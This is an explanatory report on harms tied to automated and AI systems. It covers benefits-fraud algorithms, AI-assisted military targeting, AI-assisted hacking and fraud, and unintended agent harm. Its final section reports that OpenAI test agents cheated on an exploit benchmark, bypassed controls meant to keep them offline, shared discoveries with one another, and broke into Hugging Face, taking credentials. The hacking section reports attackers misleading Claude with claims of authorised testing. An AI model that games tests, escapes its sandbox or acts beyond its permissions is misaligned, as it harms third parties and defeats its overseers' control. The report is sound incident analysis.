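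The benefits systems also made it easier to accuse someone than to answer an accusation. Robodebt looked back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so in 2016 a casual worker might need payslips from an employer that had closed years before. Someone facing a demand for A$2,000 could reasonably decide that paying was easier. Dutch parents often could not defend themselves because the tax office refused to tell them which document was missing. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* said people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", in a passage Albanese quoted. On Facebook and X, the targets had to find and report the posts themselves, usually after others had seen them.

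Errors that bring in money are also easy to mistake for success. The Dutch tax office had to recover enough from supposed fraudsters to pay for its fraud checks, so a wrong accusation improved its results. In Australia, a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The scheme continued for almost three years after heavy public criticism in late 2016. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making important first-instance rulings on benefits easy for the public to find. The Grok images came to light much sooner because they were public, but by then Grok was posting hundreds of thousands a day. No single letter or image would rank high on a severity scale for events.

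| Case | Scale | Arithmetic and fixed rules | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 433,000 people | The whole debt calculation | None |
| MiDAS | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | Averaged earnings; silence treated as guilt | None known in the fraud findings |
| Dutch benefits | 43,753 recognised victims | Full repayment for small errors; the €3,000 threshold | Selection of some cases from 2013 |
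| Facebook in Myanmar | Over 700,000 refugees, share unknown | Little | Ranking and recommendation |
| Grok images | About 3 million images | Little | Production of every image |

Robodebt is the largest case here with a firm count of people affected and a clear cause. Its central error was to divide people's annual income evenly across fortnights. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said it was not technically an AI system. It fits the OECD's broad definition, but a count limited to machine learning would exclude it, along with MiDAS and most of the Dutch scandal.

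The difference also affects which remedies would work. The Royal Commission recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. That would probably have been enough for Robodebt, because any welfare lawyer who read the rules could have spotted the averaging. A ranking model has no written rule that would reveal a problem so easily, so outsiders would need to test it on real users and see what it promotes. That requires the company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

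## How many deaths can be traced to AI-assisted military targeting?

No reliable total exists. In the cases where an automated system's role is best documented, it contributed to about six unintended deaths: three allied airmen killed by Patriot missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two farm workers in Syria in 2019 and a student in Iraq in 2024. The role of AI is disputed in two far deadlier cases. Israeli intelligence officers say that software called Lavender marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, but the army denies using AI in that way. On February 28, 2026, US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people. The Pentagon has not published its findings on how the school became a target.

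These figures leave out enemy soldiers who were killed deliberately. For example, Ukraine and Russia both fly drones whose software can steer the final approach to a target, but neither country publishes how many people these drones have killed.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires at them, either on an operator's command or automatically. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, but the Tornado did not respond, probably because its equipment had failed. The operators thought a missile was heading towards them and had very little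 time to decide, so they fired.

On April 2 another battery's software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. The Tornado case fits under assistance because people decided to shoot, while the F/A-18 case is closer to direct action.

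The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions within range of some 60 Patriot units. The software therefore had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

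### Lavender

Most of what is public about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender learned from data on known militants, then scored other people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target, so lowering it produced more targets. Early in the war that began in October 2023, the list reached about 37,000 names. Prospect's *His mother waved him off to school. He didn't return* (2026) gives the same figure.

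The officers said that the army approved the use of these lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90 percent were correct. If the same rate held for the whole list, it would have included thousands of people with no real link to an armed group:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could review the entire list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

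The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The six officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but all six were anonymous, and no outsider has examined the system or the sample behind the error rate.

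Even if the officers are right, the number of deaths linked to Lavender remains unknown, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list. Gaza's health ministry had recorded roughly 15,000 deaths by late November 2023, but many of them were unrelated to Lavender.

Many of the civilian deaths in strikes on Lavender's targets would also have happened if every name had been correct. The officers said that the army often bombed suspected militants at home and accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior one. Suppose the army carries out 100 such strikes, each of which kills the target and five bystanders, and 10 of the targets are civilians whom the software misidentified. The strikes kill 510 civilians:

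100 × 5 + 10 = 510

Perfect identification would have prevented only the 60 deaths in the 10 mistaken strikes. The other 450 people died because commanders accepted those deaths. But the army might have found far fewer people to bomb without software to supply the names, so Lavender could account for anywhere from a small part of the deaths to most of them.

### Early strikes with Maven

The US military's main AI targeting program began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used computer vision to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack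 on it. The attack killed two men on their way home from work at an olive press, and a third man lost an arm.

The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Manson's account is right, the strike is unusually strong evidence that the software made a difference, because nobody would have attacked the vehicle if the software had not detected it.

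In February 2024, the United States bombed dozens of sites in Iraq and Syria after an attack on one of its bases in Jordan. The chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. According to Airwars, a watchdog group that records civilian deaths, the US military had never before said this publicly about individual strikes. Up to three civilians reportedly died in Iraq, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Prospect names one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It is not clear what Maven contributed to choosing the target of the strike that killed him, or whether analysts would have found that target anyway.

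Early versions of Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times. Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The increase is weak evidence against the software, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year.

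### The school in Minab

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Staff had begun sending pupils home, but many parents had not yet arrived. After the first missile, the principal moved some children to a prayer room, which the second missile hit.

Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and at least 95 other people were wounded. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including a six-month-old fetus. Iranian authorities had earlier reported 168 deaths, and some reports from March put the toll at 175 or more. The later figures are more reliable because many bodies could be identified only by DNA, which took weeks.

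President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. But video showed a Tomahawk missile hitting the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base, and only the United States is known to have used Tomahawks in the war. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

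By 2026 Maven had become the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, intercepted messages and other intelligence, draws up ranked lists of targets, and suggests which unit and weapon should hit each one. It had included Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the US military hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. More than 1,000 of these were hit in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

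The preliminary US inquiry found that the strike on the school was a targeting mistake. Airwars cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The building had once been part of the base, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. Its painted walls were visible in satellite images from 2018, and the school had posted dozens of photographs of its pupils online. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

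A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September 2026. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A stray missile is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the mistake came earlier, when someone or something selected the building. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and called the failure to verify the target "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

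### Did people or software choose the school?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that human analysts were responsible, citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base had probably been on a list US analysts had compiled over decades. Staff would have reviewed it again in the day or two before the strike, but reviewers who had only old information had little reason to doubt it. Officials also told the New York Times that month that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

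Militaries have made mistakes on this scale without AI, which gives this view some support. In 1991 an American attack on a Baghdad air-raid shelter killed more than 400 people. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because American databases still had the embassy at its old address. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians.

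Later reporting suggests that Maven played a larger part. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an October Bloomberg report that cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards site and that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Some staff trusted the recommendations too much, and Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

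Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation than Albergotti's, who mostly described how the military normally chooses such targets. But Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, and they did not say that Maven ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not rule out a role for Maven. The Patriot operators also made the decision to fire at the Tornado, and they based it on the software's output.

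The stronger argument against the software is about speed and volume. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that operators have very little time to check whether targets are legitimate. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a similar point at a Washington hearing in September. The year before the war, the head of a US intelligence agency boasted that army units could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour with AI tools, or one every 3.6 seconds across all the people in a unit.

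Preparing the list in advance helps, but a longer list still leaves less time for each target. Suppose 20 analysts each have two 12-hour shifts to check everything planned for the first day. They could spend 2.4 hours on each target if there were 200, but only about 29 minutes if there were 1,000.

Yet even 29 minutes would have been enough to search for the school online or compare recent satellite images with old ones. If reviewers had that long, a better explanation than haste is that nobody had told them to look. The speed of the process is much harder to dismiss if they had only seconds, but no public source gives the time anyone spent on the school.

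More automation might have saved the children. Albergotti's sources said image-comparison software could have detected the new walls and the separate entrance, though it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a check. An automatic comparison with an ordinary online map might also have flagged the building. In that case, the military had automated choosing targets more thoroughly than checking them.

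Public databases describe the case differently. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a summary written by AI, states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* describes the system only as "reportedly implicated", although an automated classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause. Neither database had access to the military's records, so "disputed involvement" is still the right label, even though a single event with 157 deaths has a large effect on any trend.

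### Evidence that would settle it

Investigators could learn a good deal from records that the US military should already have.

| Record | Would point to people and old data | Would point to the software |
|---|---|---|
| History of the strike list | Analysts had put the school on the first-day list themselves | Maven picked it from a much larger set of possible targets |
| Review log | A reviewer had ample time and did not look at recent images | Reviewers approved long lists within seconds per target |
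| Warnings about old data | Maven showed one and staff ignored it | Maven showed none, or ranked the site highly despite its age |

The last row depends partly on how the military had set up Maven. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Marta Bo, explains that planners can choose which datasets such a system uses and that it can flag old data. If someone had switched that function off, the failure would be human but still one in the use of AI.

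These records could show what happened at Minab, but not whether the United States would have bombed the school without Maven. The base next door was a plausible target on the first day of any war with Iran, and planners working by hand from the same database might have made the same mistake. To estimate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare many strikes and see whether mistakes became more common as review times fell.

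Such a comparison could also separate the effect of volume from that of haste. Suppose planners without Maven could have hit 2,000 targets in 38 days with one mistake per 1,000 targets, or two wrong sites. At the same error rate, 13,000 targets would include 13 wrong sites, so the additional volume alone would account for 11. If hurried reviews raised the error rate to three per 1,000, the total would be 39.

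The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Representative Jason Crow asked the defence secretary to give a release date by October 26. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on November 3. The Pentagon had not published the findings as of November 26, according to O'Connor.

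Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and that they can't know whether AI helps unless someone checks the results after each strike.

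## How much have hackers and fraudsters who used AI stolen or destroyed?

The largest theft with a reported link to AI is the October 2026 attack on Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, which lost about $6.3 billion. Binance says the thieves used one of its own AI tools to get further into its systems, but nobody has shown how much the tool helped. The evidence of AI's role is stronger in some much smaller cases, such as the faked video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million in 2024. The most expensive cyberattack on record is probably still NotPetya, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017 with no known use of AI.

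People planned all of these attacks, unlike the Hugging Face break-in, which nobody ordered. The attacks that involved AI therefore belong in the assistance category.

### The faked meeting at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received an email about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes, or AI-made imitations, of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, before checking with head office.

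Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings. The fake colleagues gave orders and barely conversed, so the fraudsters did not need software that could imitate a person live. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a dataset of cyberattacks and frauds in which attackers reportedly used AI, rates the link to AI as confirmed.

This fraud would probably have failed without the deepfake, because the employee doubted the email until the call. But fraudsters had taken more without AI. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man used forged invoices and emails to get more than $120 million from Facebook and Google.

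The Arup case is the best-known deepfake fraud, but it may not be the largest. Forbes reported in 2021 that fraudsters had used a cloned voice in 2020 to persuade a branch manager in Hong Kong to send $35 million. In October 2024, Hong Kong police said a gang had taken about $46 million from many victims in romance scams, partly with deepfakes. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades the link to AI in the romance scams only as suspected.

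### Anthropic's reports on hacking with Claude

Anthropic can read the conversations of Claude users it suspects of crime. Its reports are therefore some of the strongest evidence that attackers used AI, but they contain little information about losses.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped with the break-ins, picked out valuable files, studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom and drafted the threats. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic did not say how many victims paid. If 17 victims had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, about a third of Arup's loss.

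In November 2025 Anthropic described a more automated campaign, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. China denied involvement. The group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in to make decisions perhaps four to six times per campaign. The operators had told Claude that it was doing authorised security tests.

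Several security researchers criticised the report. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other companies would need to check its account or look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected a statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second; the true rate was often several per second. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords that did not work.

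These objections mostly concern how well the campaign worked and how new it was. There is little doubt that the attackers used Claude, but the figure of 80 to 90 percent is much less certain. It also measures Claude's share of the work, not its effect on the results. For example, if Claude sent 900 of 1,000 commands but people chose the target and decided which stolen passwords to use, the attack might still have failed without the people, and it might have been too expensive without Claude. The campaign's purpose was espionage, and Anthropic gave no estimate of the damage.

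In February 2026 Gambit Security reported a theft that may have affected far more people. It said a hacker had also used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, including some 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so there must be fewer victims than records. Some of the agencies denied a breach.

### The cryptocurrency thefts of April 2026

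For cryptocurrency thefts, by contrast, public ledgers called blockchains show how much the thieves took, often to the dollar, but not what software they used to plan the theft.

In April 2026 thieves took $285 million from Drift, a derivatives exchange, and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO, a financial service that runs mainly on blockchain software. The thefts led investors to flee one major platform and caused another to fail, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency, said the attackers appeared to have used AI to select targets and design the attacks. Most experts suspect groups linked to North Korea.

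TRM Labs based this on a change in tactics. Earlier thefts attributed to North Korea had often relied on a stolen password or key, but the newer thefts took weeks of careful manipulation. Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026) reports that the company mentioned AI as a possible reason for the change, along with other techniques such as meeting the victims in person. A group that spends weeks on a target and sends people to meet its staff could have improved without AI, so greater skill is weak evidence that it used AI.

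Two entries in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents link AI to crypto thefts with much less doubt. *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) states that North Korean groups used AI for deepfakes and automated searches for weaknesses, which led to the breaches at Drift and KelpDAO. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* classes AI-enabled hacking as an AI incident and gives the Drift theft as an example. Software wrote both entries from news articles, so they add no independent evidence, and the link between AI and the Drift theft is plausible but unproven.

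### How thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance

Binance's preliminary report traces the theft of October 29, 2026 to June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding product downloaded a tampered installer, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance noticed the compromise and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his job and his colleagues.

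In September someone posing as a project director at a fake company contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software. On October 20 the attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the computers of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to transfer funds out of the wallets, and within four minutes they had emptied five of them of one currency.

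The FBI attributed the theft without qualification to North Korea, specifically to a group it calls TraderTraitor, in a statement quoted in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea rejects the finding. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of its leader, called it a "grave political provocation", according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). TRM Labs and Chainalysis, another tracing company, also suspect TraderTraitor.

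### What AI contributed to the Binance theft

The best evidence that the thieves used AI is Binance's statement about its internal tool. Binance gains little by admitting that thieves turned its software against it, although a victim has a reason to make its attackers sound sophisticated. The company has not had its findings independently checked. It plans to invite outside experts but has given no date.

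Press accounts of the report do not make clear what the tool did. It may have written or run commands for the attackers. Or it may only have had access to other employees' computers, in which case an ordinary administration program with the same access would have been just as useful to them.

Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells protection against suspicious video calls, thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused passwords, and says that "none of it required a model".

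Other experts think the attackers probably used AI themselves. They told Bloomberg that North Korean hackers seem to use language models to research targets and write them convincing messages. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, notes that this assessment is unconfirmed. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the attack, but argued that its speed and the quick dispersal of the money suggest that AI had at least improved the thieves' methods.

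Speed alone shows only that the thieves had automated the work. Elliptic, which also traces cryptocurrency, counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate it takes about three and a half days to get through 12,000 wallets:

12,000 × 25 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours

A simple script can do this. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Elliptic's co-founder thought the laundering was probably automated with human oversight, not carried out by an AI agent. The attackers also destroyed many of their tools and traces, so better evidence may never turn up.

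The use of Binance's tool therefore counts as assistance, based on the victim's account, while the attackers' use of their own models is only an inference. The counterfactual harm is even less certain, because the tool added almost nothing to the loss if the thieves would have found another way to the wallets, but the full $6.34 billion if they would not. The expected counterfactual harm is the loss multiplied by the chance that the attack would have failed without the tool. Even a 10 percent chance gives $634 million, more than twice the whole Drift theft.

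### Who bore the Binance loss

Binance bore the loss, replacing the stolen coins mostly out of its own reserves. It had replaced 98 percent of the affected assets by October 31 and announced in mid-November that it had replaced them all, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. Customers could not withdraw money for two days. When withdrawals reopened, they took out a net $4.7 billion, Reuters reported in *Binance says ‘withdrawal recovery work’ complete after $6.3bn crypto heist* (2026).

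Replacing the coins moved the loss from the customers to Binance without making it any smaller. Only money taken back from the thieves does that. Some cryptocurrencies have an issuer that can freeze them remotely, and issuers and other companies had frozen or blocked about $2.85 billion by early November. If Binance gets all of that back and nothing else, its net loss is:

$6.34 billion − $2.85 billion = $3.49 billion

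Roberts gives a net loss of about $3.8 billion, based on an earlier and lower figure for the frozen money. The FBI later seized more than $1.2 billion, and on November 23 the US government sought forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion to help Binance recover its assets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026). These sums probably overlap with the frozen money and with each other, so adding them up would count some of the money more than once.

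On November 22, another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), and Binance had not confirmed how much it had received back. The dollar value of the stolen coins also changes with their market price.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The theft came during a wave of break-ins that security companies call "Black October". *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and incident-response firms. Most had seen sharp increases in October, and many put the rise at 30 to 100 percent compared with a year earlier or the rest of 2026. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June.

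Other counts also rose, by very different amounts. Clients of Marsh, an insurance broker, reported 48 incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month of breaches by unauthorised access in the spring and 830 in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported. The daily rate rose about eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52.

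The Japanese figure is the most striking, but it counts reports, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. Marsh compared only two fortnights, so a quiet May would exaggerate the increase. The firms in the Reuters survey mostly sell security services or insurance, so they benefit financially from fear of hackers. Still, insurers, regulators and incident-response firms in several countries all reported an increase in the same month, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

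AI's share of the rise is less certain. Meredith Schnur of Marsh attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI, citing signs that attackers were using agents to find weaknesses, but she also blamed companies for taking longer to contain attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September, CyberScoop reported. It described attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

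The NCSC also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. In other words, AI has mainly let attackers make more attempts. That would raise the number of break-ins without necessarily making the worst one larger, since a company with billions to lose usually has better security than the average victim.

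Defenders' use of AI also caused disruption. On October 21, several European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Nobody has published a reliable total for the money lost in the wave.

### Counting attacks and frauds

*AI Hacking Incidents* tracks the trend over the longest period. By November 17, 2026, it listed 289 operations and graded the evidence that AI was used in each.

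| Year | Incidents | AI did part of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

In the remaining cases, AI only helped a person, for example by writing a message or faking a voice. The share of cases in which AI carried out part of the attack itself rose from 16 percent in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026. Across all four years, AI ran 25 of the attacks on its own.

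The dataset grades 146 cases as confirmed, meaning that the victim, a government, the company behind the model or the main investigator said, with evidence, that attackers had used AI. Another 110 are graded strong, usually because a security firm recognised machine-written code, and the other 33 are suspected. A confirmed grade does not show whether the attackers needed AI. The editors warn that they are counting published reports. Journalists and security firms now look for AI in every attack, so part of the growth in reported cases comes from increased attention. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

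Ordinary fraud is much more common than these operations, and most of it never gets a report of its own. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the American public, first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. It received about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million, over three times the amount stolen in the Drift theft. Most of the losses came from investment scams, and the average loss per complaint was roughly $40,000.

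About 4 percent of the nearly $21 billion in losses from internet crime reported to the FBI that year, or $893 million, had a reported link to AI. The true share could be higher, because victims may not realise that a face or a letter was fake, or lower, if people blame AI for tricks that didn't need it. Most of these types of scam existed before AI, so the $893 million is an upper limit on the harm that would not have happened without AI, but only for the complaints that the FBI counted.

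### Attacks without known AI help

Hackers did damage on this scale before they had useful AI. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and made the data on infected computers unusable. It reached companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The White House roughly estimated the total cost of repairs and lost business at more than $10 billion. The Binance loss, by contrast, is money that thieves took and can still spend.

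In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to get into Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. The attack cost UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, about $3.1 billion that year and exposed the data of about 190 million people.

The closest comparison to Binance is the February 2025 theft from Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange. The thieves took $1.46 billion after compromising a developer's laptop, according to *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for this theft too, according to *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (The Star, 2025). The theft made up roughly 40 percent of all cryptocurrency stolen that year (Fortune, 2025).

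| Event | Gross loss | Evidence that attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $10 billion | None |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.34 billion | Victim's statement about its own tool; the rest inferred |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion | None known |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.46 billion | None known |
| Drift, 2026 | $285 million | Inferred from the attackers' skill |
| Arup, 2024 | About $25 million | Confirmed |
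| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Unknown | Confirmed by Anthropic |

Binance lost over four times as much as Bybit to what the FBI believes is the same group, but this comparison isn't enough to credit AI with the difference. Bybit's thieves may have used a chatbot without anyone finding out. Language models were so common by 2025 that an attack with no known AI use could still have involved AI, so NotPetya is the only reliable non-AI comparison in the table. The group also had 20 more months to practise before the Binance theft, and money from earlier thefts to spend.

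The size of a theft also depends on how much of the victim's money the thieves can reach and whether anyone can stop the transfers. Brian Peretti, a former technology chief at the US Treasury, told Bloomberg that he did not know how anyone could move $6 billion out of a bank, because the banks at both ends must check a transfer and can often stop it. In 2016, hackers whom US prosecutors later linked to North Korea tried to steal $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Banks blocked or reversed most of the transfers, and the thieves kept $81 million, or 8.5 percent. The same percentage of the Binance transfers would have been about $540 million.

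## What harm have AI agents done that nobody intended?

The most serious known case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents obtained internal data and passwords, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public files. The best cost estimate, $4 million to $15 million, covers only OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed other cases in which their agents broke into real websites or misused them. None of the disclosed cases involved a death or an injury.

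These cases count as direct action, unlike thefts by criminals who use agents. They are hard to rank because the damage was usually much smaller than it could have been. Realised harm is the damage that occurred. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm, or much more harm, but did not. One event can involve both. If a lorry runs a red light and breaks a passing car's mirror, the realised harm is the broken mirror, and the near miss is a crash that could have killed the driver.

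### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, where they had to exploit software flaws to retrieve hidden answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these problems bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They then shared discoveries and searched outside services for solutions.

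By then, most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

Hugging Face's timeline of the July 2026 attack covers about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and July 13, or one every 22 seconds on average for four and a half days (quoted by skybrian on the forum Tildes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed.

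The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, as well as passwords for the company's databases, cloud services and messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean.

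The agents could have done far more damage. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a lack of unauthorised changes doesn't prove the agents couldn't have made any. They had found 14 exposed user credentials that allowed changes to files. Hugging Face had 18 million individual users and 200,000 business clients, according to Fortune (2026), and many of them download models to run on their own computers. Malicious code in one popular model could have reached many other companies.

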